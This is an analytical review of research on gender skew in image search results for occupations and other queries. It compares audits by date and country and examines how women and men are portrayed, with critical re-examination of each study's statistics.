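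The comparison between 2013 and 2019 has weak points. Celis and Keswani describe the 2013 data as the top 400 results with a tenth of them labelled, whereas Kay and colleagues describe the top 100 with three labels for every picture, so the 2013 figure may rest on a different portion of the data. Agreement between the 2019 labellers was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.58. Of every 100 pictures collected, 35 were labelled as showing men and 26 as showing women, so women make up 43% of those 61 pictures, not 45%. Averaging by occupation could explain the difference. Using 43% instead of 45% still gives an m of about 25%.

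*An Image of Society* (2021) seems to contradict this rise. It compared search results with the 2020 workforce and found "little improvement" on Kay and colleagues' data, estimating that women made up 42% of the people pictured for a field that is 50% women. The 42% doesn't show a decline from the 2013 estimate of "about 45%". That estimate was 43.5% before rounding, with a margin of about five points on either side, so the two results are indistinguishable.

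Both papers can be right, since they measure different things. The 42% describes a hypothetical job in the middle of the range, while Celis and Keswani's averages changed mostly because of male-dominated jobs. A search engine can show many more female engineers and mechanics than before and still under-represent women by six to eight percentage points in an evenly split job.

*An Image of Society* also compared race. For an occupation with 22% people of colour, the same as their share of the US workforce, 16% of the people in the image results were people of colour. Measured by odds ratios, that shortfall is a little larger than the one for women (0.68 against 0.72). Celis and Keswani found darker skin tones in 10% of their 2019 pictures, though they did not compare race with each occupation's workforce in the same way. In 35 of the 96 occupations, the top 100 results contained nobody who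 was both dark-skinned and of the minority gender for the job.

Using images from August 2020, Guilbeault and colleagues also found women under-represented relative to US census data, across a much wider range of search terms.

### Images from after 2020

Several recent papers use search results mainly as a baseline for judging AI image generators. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) compared 15,300 DALL-E 2 pictures of 153 occupations with 2021 census labour statistics and with Google Images. DALL-E 2's pictures were more skewed than Google's.

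For *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) searched Google for "A portrait of" followed by each of 1,016 job titles from O*NET, a US government-backed database, and saved the first ten pictures for each. Across all 10,160 pictures, women made up 44.5% of the people shown, compared with 46.8% of employed people in the United States. They report no significant difference and conclude that Google's pictures are representative of the population's gender split.

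Women made up 44.5% of the people in the search results and 46.8% of all workers, but these figures don't show that women appear as often as they do each job. The workforce figure gives more weight to larger occupations, while the search figure uses ten pictures per job title, so every occupation counts equally. The two could be close by accident, or because women were badly over-represented in half the jobs and under-represented in the other half. For example, a search engine that showed 45% women for every job, from plumbers to nurses, would produce nearly the same average.

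Zhou and colleagues added "a portrait of" to job titles, which probably brings up different pictures from the job title alone. They detected gender with Face++, one of the classifiers that Feng and Shah had found too inaccurate for search results. Their significance test is also puzzling, because a gap of 2.3 points in a sample this large would be significant if each picture counted as a separate observation.

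Gleason and colleagues studied images from people's real searches in August 2022. Few of those searches concerned occupations, and the study compared the results with women's share of the population, so it also doesn't show whether women appear in proportion to their share of the workforce.

The most recent audit to compare image search results with the actual workforce covers only ophthalmologists. Gandhi and colleagues found that men made up 64% of the people pictured, compared with 71% to 73% of the profession. They searched for ten subspecialties on four search engines between 1 and 15 September 2024, using private browsers with location settings switched off, and kept 25 pictures per subspecialty from each engine. The gender mix did not differ significantly between engines.

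Women's share of the pictures is seven to nine percentage points higher than their share of the jobs in this mostly male profession, the reverse of the 2013 finding. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for 64% of 1,000 pictures runs from about 61% to 67%.

The design probably inflates the gap, though, because every subspecialty contributed 100 pictures regardless of size. Men were 82% of the vitreoretinal surgeons pictured. According to figures that Gandhi and colleagues cite, 47.2% of male subspecialists and 22.0% of female ones work in that subspecialty. If women are about 27% of subspecialists, vitreoretinal surgeons make up about 40% of the total but only 10% of the pictures. Weighting them by their actual numbers would raise men's share of the pictures to about 70%, close to the real figure. General ophthalmologists, who are not subspecialists, would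 dilute that effect, so the true gap lies between one and nine points.

Women were also overrepresented in the pictures of paediatric ophthalmologists. They were 58% of the people pictured, while the same workforce figures imply that about 49% of the subspecialists are women. With only 100 pictures, chance could account for the nine-point difference.

### What has changed since 2013?

The table lists the audits by the date of their images. In the first and fifth rows, the workforce figure is 50% because the estimate is for a hypothetical job split evenly between women and men. The table omits *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, which also compared its summer 2018 results with the workforce, because it covered only four professions on four digital platforms.

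| Images collected | Audit | Jobs | Women in the pictures | Women in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Kay and colleagues | 45 | 43.5% (estimated) | 50% |
| July 2013 | Kay and colleagues' data in Celis and Keswani | 96 | 37% | No matching average |
| July–September 2018 | Pew Research Center | 105 | 40% | 46% |
| December 2019 | Celis and Keswani | 96 | 45% | No matching average |
| About 2020 | *An Image of Society* | Common occupations | 42% (estimated) | 50% |
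| Before March 2024 | Zhou and colleagues | 1,016 titles | 44.5% | 46.8% of all workers |
| September 2024 | Gandhi and colleagues | Ophthalmologists | 36% | 27% (US), 29% (Canada) |

Only two pairs of rows in the pictures column measure the same thing twice. The estimates for an evenly split job, 43.5% in 2013 and 42% in about 2020, show no change. The averages for the same 96 search terms rose clearly, from 37% in 2013 to 45% in 2019, almost entirely because of mostly male jobs. The column as a whole should not be read as a time series, because it mixes estimates for an evenly split job with averages over whatever jobs each team chose.

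The evidence suggests that by 2020 Google was showing more women than before in male-dominated jobs, probably close to their real share, but women were still somewhat under-represented in evenly split jobs and in the most female-dominated ones. Individual jobs do not always follow the average, and small changes in search wording can affect the results. According to the University of Washington, results for "CEO" later matched the workforce, while "CEO United States" still returned fewer women.

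The table is not enough to establish a trend after 2020. The gap of 2.3 points in Zhou and colleagues' data is smaller than Pew's gap of six points, but the two teams used different search terms, numbers of pictures, software and benchmarks. Ophthalmology is mostly male, yet women make up a larger share of its pictures than of its workforce. Pew found the same for electrical engineers in 2018.

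## Does the skew hold for other queries, engines and countries?

Most audits search for a few dozen to about a hundred job titles, nearly always in English and on Google. When researchers search for thousands of other words for people, men still outnumber women in the results by a modest margin. That margin disappears in the results of image searches that a panel of Americans actually made, few of which named a job. Results for the same gender-neutral word range from mostly men in some countries to mostly women in others.

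### Thousands of words for people

The broadest test is the audit that Guilbeault and colleagues ran in August 2020. Their 3,495 search terms for kinds of people returned 349,500 pictures, 100 for each term. (Their abstract mentions more than a million images, which must include supplementary sets, such as 491,169 pictures from searches like "female doctor".)

On their scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average was 0.14 across the 2,986 words that they could also measure in text. Adding 1 and halving the result converts a value on this scale into men's share of the faces, so the faces for the average word were 57% men and 43% women. Men outnumbered women for 62% of the words.

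| What the value describes | Value on the scale | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google images, 2,986 words for people | 0.14 | 57% | 43% |
| Google images, 685 occupations | 0.15 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| US workforce in 2019, same 685 occupations | 0.08 | 54% | 46% |

Searches for occupations returned almost the same gender balance as the whole list of queries, so auditors' preference for job titles does not explain why men outnumber women. But the shortfall of women is only 3.5 points when measured against the workforce instead of an even split. That is between the six points Pew Research Center found in 2018 and the 2.3 points in Zhou and colleagues' later data.

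The workforce comparison is rougher than the count of 685 search terms implies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 535 occupations when Kay and colleagues used its data, so many of the terms probably share a benchmark. For example, "cardiologist" and "cosmetic surgeon" may both have been compared with the figure for all physicians and surgeons. Each term also counts equally, as in the averages from Pew and from Zhou and colleagues.

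Guilbeault and colleagues found that the male skew remained when they controlled for how often Americans search for each word, repeated pictures, the order of results, and words that name a gender, such as "uncle". The skew grew when software, rather than people, labelled the faces. It also persisted when they added "female" and "male" to the searches.

### Can a count of faces be compared with a score for words?

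In the paper's most quoted comparison, the average male bias was 0.14 in Google's images and 0.03 in Google News articles. Guilbeault and colleagues describe the bias as more than four times stronger in images, but the two numbers measure different things on the same scale.

The team analyzed the text with a word embedding, a model that places words used in similar contexts close together in a 300-dimensional space. The model was trained on a 2013 collection of more than 100 billion words from Google News. The team calculated how far each word for a person lay from a female cluster ("woman", "her", "she", "female", "girl") and from a male one ("man", "his", "he", "male", "boy"). The raw score was the difference between the two distances.

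Raw text scores ran only from −0.42, for "chairwoman", to 0.33, for "guy". To make them cover the same range as the picture scores, the team in effect divided male scores by 0.33 and female scores by 0.42. A picture score of 0.3 means that 65% of the faces are men. A text score of 0.3 means that the word leans about 30% as far towards men as "guy" does, which can't be converted into a percentage of people.

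The stretching can also create an average lean by itself. Suppose half the words had a raw score of 0.1 towards men and half had 0.1 towards women. The male half would become 0.30 and the female half −0.24, so the average would be 0.03, the published figure for Google News, even though the raw scores balance exactly. The actual raw scores will not be this neat, but the average still depends so much on two extreme words that "four times stronger" has no clear meaning.

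An article can also leave gender out by describing what a doctor did without a name or pronoun, whereas a picture of the doctor's face nearly always gives viewers some clue to gender. This difference would make pictures look more gendered than text even if the measure of text were perfect.

The order of the words is more trustworthy than the averages, because rescaling does not change it. Words that lean male in text also tend to lean male in images (r = 0.5), so either measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Rescaling also does not change the result that 62% of words lean male in images and 56% in text, though this result depends on where the text measure sets its zero. Guilbeault and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other rescaling methods, other anchor words and other models, including one they trained on news from 2021 to 2023. These checks make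 it unlikely that a quirk of one model explains the results, but they all still compare distances between words with counts of faces.

The team's experiment on users compared pictures with text more directly, without using a word embedding. People searched for occupations and uploaded either a picture or a written description. Annotators labelled each upload as female, male or neutral, and the pictures were more strongly gendered by 0.42 on the scale.

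The team also asked 2,500 online workers which gender they would expect for each word, using a slider with the same end points. The pictures were only 0.025 more male than the workers expected. People may have used the slider to show how confident they were rather than to estimate a percentage, but the gap is small either way.

The replication on Wikipedia has a different problem, which is that its "Wikipedia" text model learned mostly from newswire stories. Bri and Bayer (2024) point this out in *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, a review in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. The model's documentation lists Wikipedia together with Gigaword, a newswire archive that supplied about 4.3 billion of the 5.6 billion words, so the model can't show how Wikipedia's text represents gender. This doesn't affect the count of Wikipedia's pictures, which are more skewed than Google's,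 with men making up 68% of the faces.

### What people actually search for

Guilbeault and colleagues' list covers the words in a dictionary, whereas Gleason and colleagues recorded what people typed into search engines. Between August and December 2020, they recruited a panel of US residents through the survey company YouGov, and 926 members installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing. The study used 54,070 different image queries from 643 of them. In August 2022, the team sent every query to both Google and Bing from an address in Boston.

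The team then looked for open-ended queries about people, which leave open who appears in the results. This excludes queries like "Taylor Swift" and "fall outfits women".

| Filter | Queries left | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,070 | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the pictures show people | 21,539 | 40% |
| No named person or other named thing | 4,387 | 8% |
| Safe for work | 3,728 | 7% |
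| Manual review | 1,481 | 3% |

The largest cut removed queries for named people and things, which made up four in five of the queries whose results showed people. In most of these searches, the user had already decided who or what should appear.

Gleason and colleagues give no separate figure for occupations because they have no such subject category. They would count a search for "surgeon" under medicine and one for "professor" under education. Fashion made up more than 30% of the 1,481 queries, so even if all the others had named a job, occupations would account for less than 2% of the 54,070. The true share is probably far lower, because the published examples include "tattoo", "exercise", "sitting" and "covid patients". The 2% limit could be too low only if the filters wrongly removed many job titles.

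To measure gender, the team hired workers to label the faces in the top 15 results for 220 of these queries. Slightly more people looked feminine than masculine on both engines, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. No subject had a share of feminine-looking people significantly different from 50.4%, the share of US residents who are women.

That is weaker evidence of balance than it sounds, because each subject contributed at most 20 queries, so the margins are wide. The 95% interval for women's share of the pictures was 19% to 48% for sports and 46% to 83% for fashion. The sports interval lies entirely below half, and the sports result lost significance only after correcting for testing 15 subjects at once. The paper describes sports and fashion as conforming to gender stereotypes.

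The sample also underrepresents fashion. It includes at most 20 queries from each subject, so fashion makes up 9% of the labelled queries but more than 30% of real ones. The interval for women's share in fashion has a midpoint of about 65%. If women average about half in the other subjects, weighting fashion by its share of real queries would raise women's overall share by roughly three percentage points.

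These results are compatible with Guilbeault and colleagues' finding of 57% men. The searches included terms such as "tuxedo" and "stretching", which don't name kinds of people, and the two teams collected their pictures two years apart. Images can skew male across dictionary words and still be roughly balanced, or slightly majority female, across the most common searches. Occupation audits describe only a small part of image search. The panel was also 80% white and entirely American, so other users may search for different things.

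### Job titles in 18 countries

Pew Research Center extended its 2018 audit to 18 members of the G20 group of large economies. It started with 100 popular job titles and had them translated into 12 other languages. Only 20 jobs returned enough relevant pictures in at least three-quarters of the languages. Even then, some combinations of job and country were missing, which left 307 searches and 30,236 images. Some translations brought up irrelevant pictures, as when the Arabic word for "janitor" returned football goalkeepers in Saudi Arabia.

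The jobs with the highest and lowest shares of women were the same across languages. On average, the share was highest for housekeepers, customer service representatives and nurses, and lowest for chief executives, clergy and professors. Women were 84% of the people pictured for "nurse" in Japanese and 80% in British English. For "professor" they were 22% in German and 19% in Hindi. The classifier Pew used tends to make lopsided results look more balanced, so the real differences may be larger.

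These figures show a shared pattern, but they don't establish under-representation, because Pew could not obtain matching workforce data for every country. The actual share of women among nurses in Japan, for example, could be 84%, higher or lower.

Grammar also complicates the comparison. In languages with separate words for male and female workers, Pew searched for whichever form speakers use when they don't know the person's gender. This was usually the masculine, as with "Musiker" in German, but the translators recommended the feminine for "nurse" in Italian. A masculine title probably brings up more men, and a feminine one more women, so the wording may explain some of the stereotyping in these languages, but not the results in English or Japanese, where "nurse" has no gender.

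Pew also reported that the first woman appeared, on average, at about position 16 for "CEO" and 13 for "professor", while the first man appeared at about position 2 for both. If about 20% of the people pictured for "professor" were women, chance would put the first woman at about position 5. Google may have ranked women lower, but a few countries whose pages contain almost no women could also raise the average a lot. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

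### Do a country's results reflect its inequality?

Three audits compared search results in many countries with a national statistic about women. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched for "person". Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024), in *Finding the white male*, searched for the name of each country's parliament followed by "person". *Invisible in Search?* searched for "Holocaust victim" and its plural.

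| Query | Countries | Images collected | Women in the pictures | Correlation with the national statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 37 | August 2021 | No average given | 0.47 (gender equality) |
| "Person" | 52 | November 2021 | About 10% to 70% | 0.50 (gender equality) |
| Lower or only chamber | 56 | August 2023 | 29.2% | 0.37 (women's share of seats) |
| Upper chamber | 28 | August 2023 | 29.1% | 0.52 (women's share of seats) |
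| "Holocaust victim(s)" | 35 | By 2025 | 40% | 0.06, not significant (gender equality) |

Vlasceanu and Amodio's study covered 58 different countries, though many accounts misstate the number. The researchers tried to search through a virtual private network from all 153 countries in the World Economic Forum's 2020 gender gap index, which scores countries on women's position in work, education, health and politics. They connected in only 37 countries in the first round and 52 in the second. A summary by IPR, a public relations institute, gives the number as 153.

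In each country, a research assistant searched in the main local language and counted the women and men in the top 100 pictures. Men were about 90% of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Searches in countries with more gender inequality tended to show more men. The gender inequality index accounted for 22% of the variation between countries in the share of men in the first round and 25% in the second.

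The measurements were noisy. Among countries included in both rounds, results collected three months apart correlated at only 0.60, with a different assistant counting each time. Noise weakens correlations, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.50. Dividing 0.50 by the square root of 0.60 gives an estimate of about 0.65.

Countries differ in much more than gender equality. The searches varied in language as well as location, and each language has its own stock of web pages. Countries that share a language also share many of those pages, so the 52 countries are not independent observations. Vlasceanu and Amodio controlled for the percentage of women in the population and found no significant difference between languages with and without gendered nouns. Neither check separates inequality from wealth, or from who publishes pictures in a given language.

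Language probably matters more than location. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their searches from five cities outside the United States, and Rohrbach and colleagues found similar results from different locations. Searching for the same word in several languages from one place, and in one language from many places, would settle the question, but the published studies of "person" did not do this.

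"Holocaust victim" is a counter-example. Women made up about 40% of the people pictured and less than half in every country, and the country accounted for only about 1% of the variation in gender. The correlation with gender equality was close to zero, with a 95% interval across 35 countries of about −0.3 to 0.4, which excludes the 0.50 found for "person". One plausible reason is that searches everywhere draw on the same limited set of historical photographs, so a country's present-day equality has little effect on the results. The audit also counted everyone in the pictures, possibly including perpetrators and politicians at ceremonies, which could hide differences between countries.

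#### Searches for legislators

Rohrbach and colleagues had a better benchmark than the other two audits, because every parliament has a known share of women. They write in their abstract that search engines under-represent women politicians, which is true compared with an even split. But women were about 29% of the people pictured, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide.

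Some individual chambers had large errors that the average does not show. Of the 84 chambers, 20 had significantly too few women in the pictures and 21 had significantly too many, while chance alone would produce about four such differences in total. The share of women in the pictures was 5.8 points too low for the US Senate, but did not differ significantly from the real membership for the House of Representatives. Rohrbach and colleagues had expected a consistent shortfall and acknowledge that they did not find one.

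Some of the errors probably come from the pictures. The team's software counted everyone in the 6,363 images, which came to 58,343 people, or about nine per image. A crowded photograph of a chamber can include staff and visitors.

The researchers repeated the audit in March 2024 for 20 chambers in 11 countries, using 20 automated browsers for each search to average out random variation. Women were 22.5% of the people pictured for lower chambers and 25.0% for upper ones. Their share of the pictures rose by about half a point for each extra percentage point of women in a chamber. The differences between chambers were therefore smaller in the results than in reality, which is the opposite of stereotype exaggeration.

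Searching for politicians by name leaves the engine little choice of whom to show, yet a small gender gap remains. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* searched for all 5,883 candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections and found that women's share of the people pictured was slightly below their share of the candidate lists. Name searches also return pictures of other people, such as party colleagues, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

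### Other search engines

Most of the evidence comes from Google, but the few comparisons with other Western engines, including those by Gleason and colleagues and by Gandhi and colleagues, have found similar gender results.

Russian and Chinese engines may differ more. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI on web search engines*, searched for "artificial intelligence" on Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Yandex (Russian) and Baidu (Chinese). They ran 200 automated browsers from Frankfurt on 27 February 2020, and two people coded the top 30 results.

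On most engines, more than 90% of the pictures showed AI in human form, such as a robot or a brain, but most had no identifiable gender. Male figures were almost absent from the Western engines, and female figures rarely exceeded 10% of the results. Yandex and Baidu showed more men, both as robots with masculine faces and as developers or users. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that popular culture may explain this in Russia, where several well-known stories feature male artificial beings.

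There is no correct gender mix for pictures of AI, so the study can show how the engines differ but not which is accurate. Each engine also contributed only 32 to 44 pictures after duplicates were removed, so one picture changes a percentage by two or three points. The two coders agreed only moderately on gender (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.67). Ulloa and colleagues also compared Google with Yandex and Baidu, but they searched for descriptions of people, such as "intelligent person". None of these studies tested a broad list of occupations on Yandex or Baidu.

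## How are women and men portrayed?

Image results can show women and men in the right proportions and still portray them differently. In nearly half of the occupations that Kay and colleagues audited, women's share of the 2013 pictures was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. These included engineers, pharmacists and nurse practitioners, according to a University of Washington press release archived in the AI Incident Database. But while reviewing the pictures, they noticed many sexualised images of women who were almost certainly not doing the job. They called this the "sexy construction worker problem", because the women in the results for that occupation tended to be sexualised caricatures.

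Later studies have measured how powerful the people in the pictures seem, how much of their bodies is visible and how old they look. Only Kay and colleagues and the most recent study, which looked at age, searched for occupations. The others searched for phrases such as "intelligent person", so they provide only indirect evidence about occupations. In Pew Research Center's 2018 data, the first woman on the page appeared about half a position later than expected by chance.

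### Do people who fit the stereotype look more professional?

To find out whether the construction workers were part of a pattern, Kay and colleagues took the top eight pictures of women and the top eight of men for each occupation. Online workers rated how well eight adjectives described the person in each picture: attractive, provocative, sexy, professional, competent, inappropriate, trustworthy and weird. They used a five-point scale, and at least three workers rated each picture. (In a pilot, the team had asked people to supply five adjectives of their own, which proved too difficult.)

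For each adjective, the team first used a regression to remove the effects of individual raters' habits, the rater's gender and the average difference between pictures of women and pictures of men. They then tested whether the remaining rating depended on the share of people in the occupation who are the same gender as the person pictured. That share is close to 100% for a picture of a male mechanic and close to zero for a picture of a female mechanic.

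Kay and colleagues found that people pictured in an occupation looked more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate, when a larger share of its workers were the same gender as them (p < 0.0001 for each). The people pictured also looked less provocative, though that result is weaker (p < 0.05). Kay and colleagues describe the differences as slight, but they give test statistics instead of differences in ratings on the five-point scale, so it is hard to say how much lower a female mechanic was rated than a male one.

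This result compares the majority gender in an occupation with the minority gender, though it is often read as a finding about women. A male nurse goes against the stereotype as much as a female mechanic does. Because the first step removes the average difference between women and men, the analysis can't show whether women looked less professional than men overall.

Kay and colleagues leave open why the ratings differ. The raters may have been prejudiced against people who don't fit their idea of the job, or the pictures of those people may really be worse and, as with the construction workers, not depict the occupation at all. Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers could separate them by showing raters pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's gender, so that any lower ratings for the minority gender would have to come from the raters.

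### Which character traits return women, and which men?

Psychologists find that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions), and that stereotypes assign warmth to women and competence to men. In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) tested whether image search reproduces these stereotypes. They searched the British, American, Indian and South African versions of Bing for 68 queries such as "emotional person" and "rational person", plus "person" alone, and requested up to 1,000 pictures for each search.

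Software then attached descriptive tags to each photograph, and the team inferred gender from tags such as "girl" or "boy". A clustering method sorted the traits into three groups by the gender of the people in the photographs. The last column below leaves out the "other" photographs, which mostly show mixed groups or people whose gender the tags did not indicate.

| Query | Examples of traits | Women | Men | Other | Women among those with a known gender |
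|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" alone | None | 18% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| Masculine traits | Competent, intelligent, rational, lazy, gullible | 19% | 38% | 43% | 33% |
| Neutral traits | Able, caring, competitive, helpful | 19% | 23% | 58% | 45% |
| Feminine traits | Emotional, sensitive, warm, self-confident | 37% | 23% | 39% | 62% |

The first two rows are almost the same. Bing returned about two men for every woman when the query included no trait, and adding "competent" or "intelligent" did not raise men's share. Adding a feminine trait brought up more women. These results fit the idea that men are the default better than the idea that competence in particular brings up men.

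The traits also match the stereotype only loosely. Searches for "lazy" and "gullible" returned mostly men, "self-confident" returned mostly women, and "caring" and "affectionate" were neutral. Only 41 of the 68 traits fell into the same group in all four countries. "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" returned more women in the United States and India but more men in Britain and South Africa. The agreement between countries is also less impressive than it looks, because most pairs shared about seven of the top ten pictures.

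#### Power and sex in the pictures

Otterbacher and colleagues also looked at how the pictures portrayed people who go against the stereotype. In the British results, they counted photographs tagged with a word related to power, such as "success", or to sex. The averages below come from their figures for individual traits.

| Query | Power, men | Power, women | Sex, men | Sex, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
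| "Person" alone | 64% | 35% | 2% | 35% |
| Twelve competence traits | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| Seven warmth traits | 58% | 24% | 3% | 34% |

Adding a competence trait raised the share of men's pictures with power tags by seven points and lowered women's by about the same amount. Otterbacher and colleagues call this a backlash effect, the psychologists' term for the penalties people face for not conforming to a stereotype. But women's pictures lost even more power tags, 11 points, when the trait was a warm one. The penalty for women therefore applied to both kinds of trait, while men gained only from competence.

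The gap in sexual tags is much larger. They appeared on a quarter to a third of the women's pictures and on almost none of the men's. Pictures of "competent" or "rational" women had slightly fewer sexual tags than pictures of women returned for "person".

These are crude counts of words that software chose. The list of sexual words includes "love", so a tender family photograph could count as sexual. The software may also be more likely to tag a man in a suit with "success" than a woman in one. Otterbacher and colleagues warn that their tools may add biases. Such bias could explain some of the gap in power, though it would have to be severe to produce the difference between 2% and 35% in sexual tags.

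### Faces and bodies

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used the term "face-ism" for the tendency of pictures to show men's faces and women's bodies. The face-ism index is the height of the head divided by the height of the visible body. A picture of a head alone scores 1, and a full-length picture of a standing adult scores roughly 0.13. Experiments have found that people rate someone as more intelligent, ambitious and assertive when the face is more prominent.

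For their March 2021 audit, Ulloa and colleagues calculated the index automatically from face and body outlines that Amazon's Rekognition software supplied. They searched four engines in English for "person", "intelligent person", "man", "woman", "intelligent man" and "intelligent woman". In the table, a positive gap means men's faces were more prominent than women's, and an asterisk marks gaps the paper reports as not significant.

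| Engine | Women, "person" | Women, "intelligent person" | Face gap, "person" | Face gap, "intelligent person" | Face gap, "man" and "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Bing | 32% | 28% | 0.03* | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% | −0.08 | −0.01* | −0.05 |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% | 0.17 | −0.05* | 0.03* |

The shares of women come from the paper's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The statistical model apparently entered each picture twice, once for whether it showed a woman and once for whether it showed a man, so the published ratio is the square of the number of women per man. The published standard errors fit this reading. Bing's ratio of 0.23 for "person" therefore means about 0.48 women per man, or about twice as many men as women. This matches the paper's conclusion but not the note to its table, which gives four times as many.

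Adding "intelligent" to the search cut women's share of Google's results from about half to 30%. It made little difference on Bing, as Otterbacher and colleagues had also found. Google's gap between women and men in facial prominence was also widest for "intelligent person", where the index was a little above 0.4 for women and a little above 0.6 for men. At those values, a typical picture shows a woman roughly from the chest up (about two and a half head-heights) and a man's head and shoulders (just over one and a half).

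By the paper's count, 13 of its 24 comparisons of numbers and faces went against women, four went against men and seven showed no difference. At the usual 5% threshold, its tables support 12, four and eight. Even these counts overstate the certainty, because the analyses treat about 20,400 entries as independent when they come from only about 3,200 different pictures with one face. Each picture counted about six times on average because it was returned to browsers in different places and on different days. This makes the margins of error about two and a half times too small. After a rough correction, Google's gap for "intelligent person" and Bing's for "man" and "woman" are still clear, but Google's gap of 0.03 for "man" and "woman" could be due to chance.

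Yandex reversed the usual pattern by showing women's faces more prominently than men's. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that Yandex's ranking or Eastern European conventions for portraits could be responsible, but searches in English can't determine the cause. Baidu's figures are based on few pictures, probably because it handles English queries poorly.

### Are women shown as younger?

In the largest study of portrayal, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) reported that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The age analysis is new, but it uses pictures of occupations that Guilbeault and Delecourt's earlier team collected from Google in August 2020, so it doesn't show what Google returned in 2025.

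The headline total also combines very different sources. Ordinary searches such as "doctor" returned 161,484 of the Google faces, and searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor" returned another 495,551. Most of the rest come from celebrity photographs and collections that other researchers built to train face-recognition software.

Three online workers placed each face from Google in one of seven age groups, from 0–11 to 75 and over, and the team averaged their answers. In ordinary searches, women were rated on average 0.37 of an age group younger than men. The groups span different numbers of years, but the gap is roughly three to six years if most of the people looked between 18 and 54. It was 0.29 of a group in searches that named a gender and 0.71 in pictures from Wikipedia.

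A similar pattern appears in a search unrelated to jobs. *Invisible in Search?* found that Google returned mainly older men for queries about Holocaust victims, while women were prevalent among the younger people shown. Software also detected slightly more happiness and fear, and slightly less sadness, in the women's faces than in the men's. These differences were at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

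#### Do the raters misjudge women's ages?

Raters could guess too low for women because of make-up, retouching or prejudice. The 2025 paper therefore used photographs of celebrities, whose true age can be calculated from their date of birth and the date of the picture. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in 451,562 pictures from IMDb, the film and television database. The gap was 3.27 years on Wikipedia and 5.35 years in pictures that Google returned for celebrities' names. The most common age for women was in the twenties in all three sets, while for men it was about 40 on IMDb and about 50 on Google.

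The celebrity figures show that the age gap can exist without rater error. They don't show that the raters were right about pictures of accountants or engineers, and those jobs may have no equivalent to the film industry's habit of casting young women. The team separately tested the raters on faces whose true ages it knew and found no difference in accuracy between women and men.

Retouching is a possible cause of the age gap between women and men in occupational pictures. An expert commenting on the paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) notes that beauty filters make people look 5.87 years younger on average, about the size of the gap. If publishers retouch women more than men, the women in the pictures could look younger than they are, but viewers would still see younger-looking women.

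#### Is there no such gap in the workforce?

The claim that the pictures distort reality depends on a coarse comparison with US labour statistics. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the share of women was unrelated to the median age of the workers (r = −0.05). This correlation compares whole occupations and doesn't measure whether women are younger than men within any of them.

Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their search terms to occupations in five broad industries: management, services, sales, natural resources and construction, and production and transport. Median ages for each gender were available only for these industries. In the pictures, men were older than women in all five. In the labour statistics for 2019 to 2023, women were older than men every year in sales, services, and production and transport. In management and in natural resources and construction, the age gap in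 the pictures was larger than in any year of the official figures.

The reversal in three industries is good evidence of distortion in general, but not in any particular job. These data can't show whether the women pictured as surgeons are younger than real female surgeons. In a profession that women have only recently entered in large numbers, the women would be younger on average than the men, and accurate pictures would show that.

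#### How much does status matter?

The paper's abstract calls the age gap "starkest" for occupations with high status and earnings, and Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* gives doctors and chief executives as examples. Men were more likely to look older than women in occupations with more prestige (r = 0.11 across 532 occupations) and in those with higher median earnings (also r = 0.11), but both relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation, so a job's prestige is a poor predictor of whether its pictures will show older men and younger women.

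The team also asked 1,002 Americans to rate the status of the occupations, and the correlation was even lower, at 0.08. The published test statistic implies that it was calculated across about 20,000 individual ratings, not across the 867 occupations. Individual ratings are noisy, so averaging them for each occupation would probably give a higher correlation.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the work. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who led *An Image of Society*, told Science News that discrimination against older women in the workforce had been hard to prove quantitatively. But specialists consulted by Science Media Centre Spain also had reservations. Marian Blanco Ruiz, who lectures in audiovisual communication, said that the tools used to measure bias are themselves biased, and wanted a qualitative analysis that also considers class and race. Another expert pointed out that the workforce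 data and the paper's experiment on users' beliefs and hiring preferences cover only the United States, and regards the cause of the age gap as the main open question. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that hiring practices and the objectification of women in entertainment explain the celebrity pictures, but they acknowledge that these factors can't explain the link between women and youth in text from many other sources.

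## Where does the skew come from?

Skew can enter at five points between the people who do a job and the page of results. The examples use a hypothetical search for "engineer".

| Source of skew | Example |
|---|---|
| Who does the job | Most engineers are men, so most photographs of engineers show men |
| Which pictures people make and post | A magazine illustrates an article about a mixed team with a photograph of its one male manager |
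| How pages describe the pictures | A caption calls a man "engineer" but gives only the name of the woman beside him |
| What users click | Users pick the men more often, and the engine moves those pictures up |
| What the ranking model has learned | Software scores a man at a drawing board higher for "engineer" than a woman in the same pose |

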